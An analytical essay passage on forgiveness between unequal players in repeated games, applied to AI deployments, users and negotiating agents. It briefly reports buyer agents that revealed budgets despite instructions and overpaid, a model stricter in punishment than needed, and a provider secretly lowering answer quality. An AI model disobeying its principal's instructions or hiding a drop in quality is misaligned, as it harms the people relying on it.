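The stronger player can forgive more because the weaker one has so much to lose. Compared with equality, however, this inequality raises the stronger player's limit on forgiveness by only 15 percentage points and lowers the weaker player's by 44.

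Mistakes make forgiveness more useful, but they also reduce how much each player can forgive and widen the gap between the two. If each intended move turns into its opposite with probability ε, a defection is less certain to bring retaliation, so the benefit in the formula must be multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With mistakes in 5 percent of moves, the stronger player can still forgive 67 percent of defections, but the weaker player can forgive only 1 percent. If more than about 5.6 percent of moves are mistakes, the stronger player gains by defecting even if the weaker one never forgives.

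Unequal endowments have a similar effect. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang gave two equally productive players 36 and 12 coins in a linear public goods game. If each player contributes either everything or nothing, then at w = 0.9 the richer player can forgive 91 percent of the poorer one's defections, while the poorer player can forgive only 17 percent of the richer one's.

### The argument for a more forgiving stronger player

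These limits suggest the following argument:

1. The stronger player can afford to forgive more.
2. Forgiveness restores cooperation.
3. The stronger player gains from restored cooperation.
4. The stronger player should therefore forgive more than the weaker one.

#### What forgiveness costs

The limit guarantees only that a well-informed, self-interested partner does not gain by defecting. Some partners will defect anyway, and others may expect the relationship to end sooner. If the weaker player believes w is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the stronger player's limit falls from 70 to 47 percent.

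A stronger player who misjudges a partner can lose much more than cooperation would have earned. Over an average of ten rounds, a stronger player who forgives 70 percent of defections loses 2.9 to a constant defector, while one who plays tit-for-tat loses 0.4. Full cooperation over the same length earns the stronger player only 1, so the forgiving player's loss to one constant defector cancels the gains from almost three good partners. Between equals, a player who forgives up to the limit loses 2.4 to a constant defector but earns 6 from a good partner. The stronger player can forgive more without tempting a rational partner to defect, but has smaller gains from cooperation to offset the losses when a partner is not rational.

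#### Whether cooperation returns

One forgiving player is enough to restore cooperation after an accidental defection. Suppose the weaker player plays tit-for-tat and defects by mistake. If the stronger player forgives 70 percent of defections, it retaliates 0.4 times on average before cooperation resumes. If neither forgives, they retaliate in turn until another mistake occurs or the game ends.

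The stronger player also makes mistakes, and when the weaker one retaliates, the stronger player can forgive the retaliation every time without encouraging unprovoked defections. The limit of 70 percent does not apply here, because the partner gains nothing by defecting first. Under a strategy called contrite tit-for-tat, a player who has defected by mistake accepts the retaliation and keeps cooperating. But the player has to know that it was at fault.

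When a defection is deliberate, forgiveness works only if the partner gains enough from cooperation. Zagorsky and colleagues' Forgiver helps a constant defector in every second round, so without mistakes the partner's benefit from being helped must be more than twice its cost of helping. With a 5 percent mistake rate, the required ratio rises to about 2.3. In the example of unequal power, the ratio is 3.75 for the weaker player and 1.25 for the stronger player. The stronger player could therefore use Forgiver safely, but a weaker player who used it would give the stronger player a reason to defect.

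Zagorsky and colleagues also tested how often forgiveness prevailed among 26 simple strategies, starting from 10,000 random mixtures. Most of the populations where it did not prevail settled on Grim, which cooperates until the partner defects and then always defects.

| Benefit relative to cost (b/c) | Populations in which Forgiver became the leading strategy | Populations that settled on Grim |
|---|---|---|
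| 2 | 33% | 52% |
| 3 | 77% | 18% |
| 4 | 90% | 7% |
| 5 | 93% | 3% |

Forgiveness thus does best where cooperation is valuable. This supports the argument with respect to the weaker player's response, but the stronger player gains barely more from cooperation than it gives up.

#### Who gains from forgiveness

The next table continues the example of unequal power. Both players use tit-for-tat, but one has just defected by mistake. The table shows the wronged player's expected earnings from then on if it forgives at once and if it retaliates.

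| Wronged player | Forgives | Retaliates | Gain from forgiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger player | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Either of two equals | 6.0 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Weaker player | 11.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

The stronger player has the most room to forgive but the least to gain from it. By retaliating, it saves 0.4 and loses help worth 0.45 on average in the next round. The weaker player also saves 0.4 but loses 1.35. This fits the Bonn experiment, where the players with less control over the other's payoff seemed more willing to end a deadlock.

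The weaker player would therefore like to forgive, but a reputation for forgiving would encourage the stronger player to defect. If the weaker player forgave 20 percent of defections, the stronger player would gain 0.04 from each one. Cooperation depends on the weaker player's threat to retaliate, but the weaker player loses 0.95 on balance by retaliating, so the stronger player may well doubt the threat.

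The main danger to cooperation is thus the stronger player's temptation to defect, which forgiving the weaker player does not reduce. When w is below 0.8, the stronger player gains by defecting even against a partner who never forgives. The stronger player would often do more for cooperation by promising not to exploit the weaker player than by promising to overlook the weaker player's lapses.

The argument is much stronger if the aim is to maximize the combined payoff. When the stronger player retaliates, it saves 0.4 and deprives its partner of 1.5, so the pair loses 1.1, compared with only 0.1 when the weaker player retaliates. A stronger player who cares about the partner or their joint gains should therefore forgive up to a point safely below the limit, but one who cares only about its own payoff has little reason to.

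The argument also works for a self-interested player who has more to give but receives no less in return. If the stronger player gives 1.5 and receives 1, it can still forgive 70 percent of defections, and it gains 2.6 by forgiving a mistake, as much as an equal would.

#### Whether forgiveness would spread

Selection may favour stronger players who take more, even when forgiveness benefits the pair. Stewart and Plotkin's generous players succeed partly because they meet one another. When stronger and weaker players come from separate populations, generous stronger players never meet each other, so their success depends entirely on how the weaker players behave.

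Taking more can do better in two models of unequal players. In the snowdrift game with changing roles, a strategy that defects against weaker partners can spread. In a model of hosts and symbionts, hosts that evolve slowly can come to extort their symbionts. Colnaghi and colleagues leave forgiving versions of tit-for-tat to future research, so their simulations do not show whether a forgiving strategy could compete with the one that defects against weaker partners.

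### The investment game

Rieskamp and Todd (2006), in *The Evolution of Cooperative Strategies for Asymmetric Social Interactions*, let forgiving and unforgiving strategies compete in an asymmetric game. In each round, an investor and a trustee each receive 10 units. The investor can send any part of their 10 units to the trustee, and the amount triples. The trustee then decides how much of the tripled amount to return. After each round, the game continues with probability 0.99, so it lasts 100 rounds on average.

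In each of 100 simulations, 100 agents evolved strategies for both roles over 1,000 generations. The strategies were simple rules with at most two states, such as "invest" and "don't invest". In 81 simulations, investors ended up sending nothing. In the other 19, they sent everything until the trustee returned less than about a third, then never invested again. Trustees usually returned 40 percent. Shares came in steps of ten percentage points, and this was the smallest that left the investor better off. At that share, the investor earned 12 per round and the trustee 28.

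On these terms, the investor is the stronger player because it controls more of the other's payoff. Its investment raises the trustee's payoff by 18, while the trustee's return is worth 12 to the investor. But the investor gains only 2 per round from cooperation. If the trustee keeps everything once, the investor loses its stake of 10 and needs five rounds of cooperation to recover it. Investors in these simulations were lenient about the division, accepting a tenth of the joint gain, but they did not forgive a breach.

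Rieskamp and Todd attribute this severity to how cooperation has to restart. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who has exploited the other can make amends by cooperating first. A trustee has nothing to return until the investor sends money again, so the exploited investor has to take the next risk.

Two further sets of simulations support the view that asymmetry matters. When the players chose at the same time and had only two options each, 14 simulations still ended in cooperation, and 13 of those had the same unforgiving investor. When the trustee could also make a payment without first receiving an investment, which turned the game into a prisoner's dilemma, none ended in cooperation.

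The difference in forgiveness is clearer when strategies can be more complex, with up to four states. In the investment game, 23 simulations ended in fully efficient cooperation, always with the unforgiving investor. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma reached near-full cooperation in 26 simulations, with 18 different strategies. Only two of these strategies ever stopped cooperating for good, and 15 included a tit-for-tat-like state in which they kept cooperating as long as the partner did.

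The result is weaker evidence against forgiveness than it appears, because players in these simulations never made a wrong move by accident. Mutation introduced new strategies, but once a game began, both players followed theirs exactly. Every low return was therefore part of the trustee's strategy, and the investor had no accidents to forgive.

The advantage of never forgiving was also small in Rieskamp and Todd's separate analysis of a few selected strategies. They assumed that 1 percent of players chose the wrong strategy at the start. Against a trustee who returned just over a third, the unforgiving investor averaged 10.25 per round, while a forgiving one, who withheld investment for one round after a low return, averaged 10.24. The forgiving investor did much worse only against a trustee who never returned anything, averaging 5 instead of 9.9.

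People were more tolerant than the evolved investors. In an experiment by Rieskamp and Gigerenzer that Rieskamp and Todd describe, the strategy that best matched investors' behaviour kept investing after an occasional low return and stopped for good only after repeated ones. Investors averaged 15 per round and trustees 19, out of a possible 40, so a little forgiveness was compatible with high cooperation and a fairly equal split. Rieskamp and Todd warn that they studied only one asymmetric game and its variants, and that more forgiving strategies might evolve in others.

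### How the answer depends on the advantage

A player who can replace a partner has a second deterrent, and so can overlook a single lapse without losing control. But having a good substitute also makes repairing the relationship less important, and the player can instead use the right to replace a partner for extortion, as in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment.

A better-informed player can forgive more safely if it can tell accidents from deliberate defections, since forgiving only accidents does not reward exploitation. Slow adaptation makes forgiveness riskier, because a partner can exploit a lenient policy for a long time before the player changes it. A slow player who gives way easily may also lose the better terms that the Red King effect would otherwise bring.

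The percentages in the table come from the examples above, at w = 0.9. The last column assumes that the player cares mainly about its own payoff.

| Advantage | Room to forgive | Gain from forgiving | Should this player forgive more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More control over the other's payoff, but less received in return | 70%, against 11% for the partner | Small | Only slightly, but much more if joint gains matter |
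| More to give, with no less received in return | 70%, against 56% for the partner | Large | Yes |
| Larger endowment, equal productivity | 91%, against 17% for the partner | Small | Only slightly, but much more if joint gains matter |
| Higher earnings from cooperation, but less control | 11%, against 70% for the partner | Large | No, because leniency invites exploitation |
| Right to replace the partner | Large, because the threat remains | Small if a good substitute is available | Single lapses, if the partner is hard to replace |
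| Ability to recognise accidents | Unlimited for accidents | Depends on the value of the relationship | Yes, for accidents |
| Slower adaptation | Small if partners learn to exploit leniency | Uncertain, since leniency may mean worse terms | Usually not |

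## Large AI deployments and individual users

A company that offers an AI system to the public has several of these advantages at once. A deployment is one AI system that a company runs under a single policy and that talks with many people at the same time. Each conversation is with one person, who can use the service fairly or abuse it, and can stay or leave.

### Which way each inequality runs

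A good answer about a drug interaction or a dispute with a landlord can greatly benefit the person who asked. The company running the deployment gets a small fee, and a user who cheats usually does it little harm. The deployment is therefore the stronger player in a single exchange. As in the model of Colnaghi and colleagues, it gives the larger benefit and receives the smaller one, so it has less reason to cooperate. Exceptions include a user who gets help with a fraud and harms many other people.

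Losing one customer barely changes an AI company's revenue, but a small cut in quality saves it money in every conversation. When a user complains about a single answer, the company is weighing a decision that affects millions of them.

Both sides can end the relationship. Terms of service usually allow a provider to restrict or suspend an account that breaks its rules, and where users can appeal, the provider normally decides the appeal. A suspended user may lose stored conversations and work built around the service. The provider's power to suspend resembles the right to replace a partner in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment, where many double players used that right to give less than they received. But the single players in the experiment competed for two places, whereas a software company can usually serve a new customer without removing an old one, so it gains little from replacing people.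 Users can switch providers, which helps if a rival offers something similar and they notice that the service has got worse.

Each side also knows things that the other does not. The provider can compare one user's behaviour with that of millions of others, and it knows the system's instructions and test results. The user sees only their own conversations but knows whether their refund claim is true, which the system may be unable to check. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) applies an argument by the philosopher Joseph Heath to AI. Heath holds that conflicts of interest favour organisations because individuals have far fewer resources for making decisions.

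Knowing what the other side wants does not guarantee a better deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, negotiate with information about their partner's preferences. The models described those preferences accurately but did not reliably get more for themselves, and the final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers.

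A difference in how fast the two sides adapt can favour either one. A model's policy stays much the same between updates, then changes for everyone at once, while users experiment every day and copy what works. In the Red King models, the slower side gains because it stays selfish until the other gives way. But a deployment with a lenient policy is at a disadvantage when it changes slowly, because its users have time to discover the leniency and exploit it.

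### Where the models stop fitting

Most models of reciprocity describe a player who responds to one partner at a time. An AI deployment applies one policy to millions of people, so forgiving one user means forgiving everyone who behaves the same way. The forgiveness rate g is then the share of all detected abuses that the provider overlooks. The user also loses influence, since one cancellation gives a company no reason to revise its policy.

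A developer sets the deployment's policy, largely through training, which takes the place of reproduction and imitation in the evolutionary models. The developer can predict how users will respond before releasing a model, and can train it towards aims that bring in no money. Natural selection led the hosts to extort their symbionts, but a deployment undergoes no comparable process, and competition among a few companies is at best a loose substitute.

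When a user deals with a deployed AI system, the company receives the payoffs on the system's side. The system loses nothing when a user cheats, and it may not do what is most profitable for the company. It might grant refunds that the company would refuse, or decline to pressure a customer when the company would like it to. A user's threat to leave matters to the company, but it affects the system's replies only if training or instructions have made the system respond to such threats.

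### People playing against machines

Whether leniency is safe depends partly on how people treat a machine that cooperates. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues studied this in nine US experiments, reported in *Algorithm exploitation* (2021). In their trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player could then choose 70 points each, or 100 for themselves and nothing for the first player.

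When a human had trusted them, 75 percent of second players chose the equal split, compared with 34 percent when an AI had trusted them. They had expected the AI to treat them no worse than a human would, with 83 percent predicting that the AI would cooperate and 79 percent predicting that a human would. Wanting to outdo the AI was not their main motive either. In another game, defecting against a cooperator would have put players ahead of their partner but reduced their own earnings, and they cooperated about as often with an AI as with a human.

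*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. The table compares how often participants cooperated.

| | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
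| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

Neither of the Japanese differences was statistically significant. People who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt, on a scale from 0 to 6, at 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. The willingness to exploit machines therefore varies between societies, and a company with users in many countries cannot assume that it is the same everywhere. The Japanese data date from the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In both countries, the AI could not talk, and each person interacted with it only once.

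Repetition and conversation make a large difference to cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against the language model GPT-5.2. Each player earned 30 if both cooperated and 17 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 37 and the partner got nothing. Participants played seven of these repeated games, each with a 0.8 probability of continuing after every round.

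Without communication, participants cooperated in 49 percent of rounds. One chat before each game raised this to 84 percent, and a chat before every round raised it to only 85 percent. Participants who chatted with another human before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the AI, although the gap was no longer statistically significant in the last three games.

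People's strategies did depend on whether their partner was a human or an AI. With chat before every round, an estimated 40 percent of participants played tit-for-tat against a human, but none did against the AI. An estimated 40 percent cooperated unconditionally with the AI, compared with 15 percent with a human. These estimates are rough because strategies are hard to tell apart when almost no one defects.

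GPT-5.2 mostly played tit-for-tat. It rarely defected first, so breakdowns in cooperation almost always began with the human. It then punished for longer than people did. Judging by the payoffs, it seems to have been stricter than necessary. A participant can expect 150 points per game from always cooperating with a cooperative partner, and 105 + 80g from always defecting against a partner who forgives a share g of defections. The AI could therefore have forgiven up to 56 percent of defections before constant defection earned more points than cooperation.

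Results from single encounters are again less favourable. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes experiments by Dvorak and colleagues in which people were less trusting, fair and cooperative when they knew that their partner was GPT. It also describes a study in which people and language models cooperated at high rates when the model was told to care about fairness, but not when it was told to be cooperative or selfish. People may therefore cooperate more with a model that requires something in return than with one that cooperates unconditionally.

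People may also treat humans and machines alike when they cannot see who did what. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) assigned 236 people to public goods groups of three humans and one computer player labelled either human or AI. Participants saw only the group's total contribution. The label changed average contributions by less than 5 of the 100 tokens available, if at all. The two-player experiments are more relevant to conversations with a chatbot because the user knows which partner is the machine.

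### Mixed populations of people and AI systems

If AI systems become common partners, their policies could also change how people treat one another. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) compares two such policies in a model of single-round prisoner's dilemmas in which people learn by imitation. A Samaritan AI helps everyone, while a Discriminatory AI recognises what each person is about to do and helps only those who cooperate.

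In the donation game, a Samaritan AI helps people whether or not they cooperate, so it gives them no material reason to cooperate. Cooperation then spreads only if people copy the AI's example. A Discriminatory AI gives the benefit b only to cooperators. If such AI systems make up a share α of all partners, the payoff from cooperating exceeds the payoff from defecting by αb − c, so cooperating is the better choice when α is above c/b. Direct reciprocity has the same threshold, except that it applies to the probability of meeting again instead of the share of discriminating partners.

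The next table shows the share of AI partners above which everyone ends up cooperating, calculated from Booker and colleagues' equations for very large populations with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1.

| Intensity of selection | Samaritan AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 50% |

Unconditional help works well when payoffs have little influence on people's behaviour, but hardly works when their influence is strong. The model assumes that people imitate an AI as readily as one another, which is doubtful for a commercial service. Users may see a chatbot's patience as a feature of the product rather than an example to follow. The Discriminatory policy does not require people to imitate the AI, but it requires accurate judgements about them, and Booker and colleagues assumed these judgements were perfect in their main results.

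*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) models the ultimatum game, in which the two sides have unequal roles. The 100 human proposers offer either half or a tenth of a sum, and the 100 human receivers either accept any offer or insist on half. Some AI agents always offer half, and others always refuse less than half.

AI receivers that refused low offers did more to make humans fair than AI proposers that made generous ones. When payoffs had little influence, a single strict AI receiver was enough to make both human groups fair, while a single generous AI proposer made only the human proposers fully fair. When payoffs had a very strong influence, it took 58 strict receivers to make both groups fair, and generous proposers achieved nothing on their own. A generous proposer gives undemanding receivers as much as demanding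 ones, so receivers gain nothing by insisting on a fair share. A strict receiver makes low offers fail, so the people who make them earn less.

Song and colleagues also tested an AI proposer that predicts what each person will accept. It offers half to people who would refuse a smaller share and a tenth to everyone else. It took fewer of these agents to make both groups fair, because people who had accepted low offers learned that they would get more by refusing them.

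A company could use the same policy to profit from customers who ask for little. The policy gives the smallest share to whoever asks for the least. In the model, this is a temporary stage before shares become fair. But customers who never learn what others get have no reason to start asking for more, so the company would keep the difference.

### Negotiation between agents of unequal ability

Differences in ability matter most directly when software bargains for both sides. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, agents traded the real belongings of 69 of the company's employees. Each agent interviewed its owner, received a budget of $100 and then bargained without further instructions. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone had the larger model, Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller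 Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

For the same item, a seller represented by Opus got $2.68 more than one represented by Haiku, and a buyer represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial because the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 in one market and $38 in another, with the same buyer and seller, because a different model represented the seller. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or sales.

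The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 11 of them preferred what Haiku had bought and sold for them. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered for a friendly market, so a commercial market might produce larger gaps or more suspicion.

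*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated sales of cars, electronics and houses between agents built on nine language models, all now old. The table covers 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and three others as weak ones.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount from the retail price | Change in average payment |
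|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 6% | – |
| Weak | Strong | 3 to 5% | 1 to 2% more |
| Strong | Weak | 11 to 17% | 7 to 14% less |

A weak model cost sellers more than it cost buyers. Zhu and colleagues still worry about consumers who rely on a small model on their own device while merchants use large ones. Even a 2 percent loss adds up over many purchases. The mean payment was about $1.4 million, so the averages mostly reflect the most expensive goods and may not apply to everyday shopping.

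Some buyer agents also revealed their budget when the seller asked, although they were instructed not to unless necessary, and some then paid more than the retail price. Agents with generous budgets got smaller discounts even when they didn't reveal them, because they accepted the first price within budget. Richer customers could therefore pay more simply because their agents are given a higher spending limit.

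Failure to reach agreement seems to be a smaller problem. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents with private information agreed in 98.9 percent of cases and captured 95.4 percent of the possible joint gains. But they took about three rounds, while ideal bargainers would have needed 1.25. After discounting for delay, they lost a third of the gains, and more when the buyer was the impatient side.

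### How much abuse a provider can forgive

An invented service shows how the limit on forgiveness might apply to a deployment. In each session, a user can cheat in a way that saves them 2, for example by claiming credit for a fault that never happened. Unless the provider forgives this, it withholds good service in the next session. The chance of a next session is one half, so w = 0.5. The highest safe forgiveness rate is then

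g = 1 − 2/(0.5 × value of good service to the user).

The second column of the table gives the result. Each of the other columns changes one assumption. "None" means that even a provider who never forgives fails to deter cheating.

| Value of good service per session | Provider withholds one session | Provider suspends the user for good | Provider withholds one session, and a rival's service is worth half as much |
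|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 75% | 20% |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | None |
| 3 | None | None | None |

For the user who values the service at 3, losing a session lowers the payoff by only 1.5 on average, which is less than the 2 gained by cheating. Permanent suspension does not deter this user either. An honest session is worth only 1, because the user gains 3 from the service but gives up 2 by being honest, and the user can expect only one more session.

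A good rival service makes losing access less painful, so the provider can safely forgive less. Being able to switch therefore protects honest users from bad terms, but it also shields dishonest users from punishment. The provider can most safely be lenient with people who depend heavily on the service, who are also the easiest to exploit.

These limits assume that the provider detects every abuse. If it detects four in five, the first user's limit falls from 60 to 50 percent. If it detects fewer than two in five, strictness alone cannot deter even this user, and the provider would do better to improve detection or make the abuse harder.

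### What could discipline the deployment

Now suppose the provider is the one tempted to cheat. Each user brings it 3 per session, and good service costs it 1 more per session than poor service. If it chose the quality for each user separately, one user's threat to leave for good would be enough to deter poor service when the chance of another session is w = 0.5. But it chooses one quality for everyone. With a million users, poor service saves it a million in a single session, while losing one user costs it an average of 2 in future earnings.

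The threat of leaving works only if enough users carry it out. The calculation is the same as for the garage customer who checks a fraction of the work, except that the fraction is now the share of users who notice the decline and leave. Half of all users would have to leave at w = 0.5, but only about 6 percent at w = 0.9, because the company then loses many future sessions with each departure. Long relationships therefore make a deployment easier to discipline, provided that long-standing users can still leave.

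Competition lets users switch providers, but they first have to notice that something is wrong, and most participants in Project Deal did not. Independent tests of quality could help, since a published comparison informs everyone at once.

Leaving together is harder to organise. Hila cites the economist Mancur Olson's argument that each member of a large group has a reason to let others do the work. Hila also suggests that people who rely on AI for sensible personal reasons can together become locked into habits that lower shared standards of knowledge. Institutional rules and better communication among users could make this less likely.

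The law can make one user's complaint matter, because a penalty can apply however few customers leave. Its effect still depends on enforcement. If a regulator catches one poor session in ten, the penalty for each one caught must exceed 10 to outweigh the saving of 1 on every poor session.

A developer can also train the system to treat people well when nobody is checking. Only this safeguard operates inside every conversation, including those with users who would never complain or sue. Its weakness is that the developer chooses the training and can change it. Outsiders can more easily hold the developer to its intentions if it publishes the rules it trains for and lets others test the system against them.

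### Should the AI side be more forgiving?

The first argument for forgiveness is that many exploits do a provider very little harm, while losing a useful service can harm a user a lot. In the invented example, a provider that withholds a session worth 10 in response to an abuse worth 2 destroys far more value than the abuse took, and some of the people it punishes will be innocent. GPT-5.2's play also suggests that current systems may be stricter than deterrence requires.

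Friendliness can also help in negotiations. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people wrote instructions for bargaining agents. Warm agents claimed less in each deal but reached deals more often, so they gained more in total where the two sides could create joint gains.

A forgiving system can still refuse harmful requests. It can refuse to help with a fraud every time and answer the same person's next question normally.

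The main argument against forgiveness is that people can exploit it. Many participants in the United States exploited a cooperative machine with little guilt, and in the population models unconditional kindness stopped working once people paid close attention to payoffs. An anonymous user who never returns has no future service to lose, so no forgiveness rate deters them. Because every user meets the same policy, an exploit that one person discovers can spread to thousands before the company reacts. The company may then recover the cost through higher prices or tighter limits for honest customers, who did not benefit from its generosity.

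These objections are strongest against forgiving abuses that are easy to copy or that come from people with no continuing relationship with the provider, and much weaker against overlooking a long-standing user's small first lapse. A provider that recognises returning users can forgive them more than strangers, and can fix a widespread exploit in the software without punishing everyone who tried it. However, people who want to stay anonymous then get less benefit of the doubt.

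Forgiving users would not remove the greater imbalance, because a company could overlook every false refund claim and still lower the quality of its AI's answers without telling anyone.
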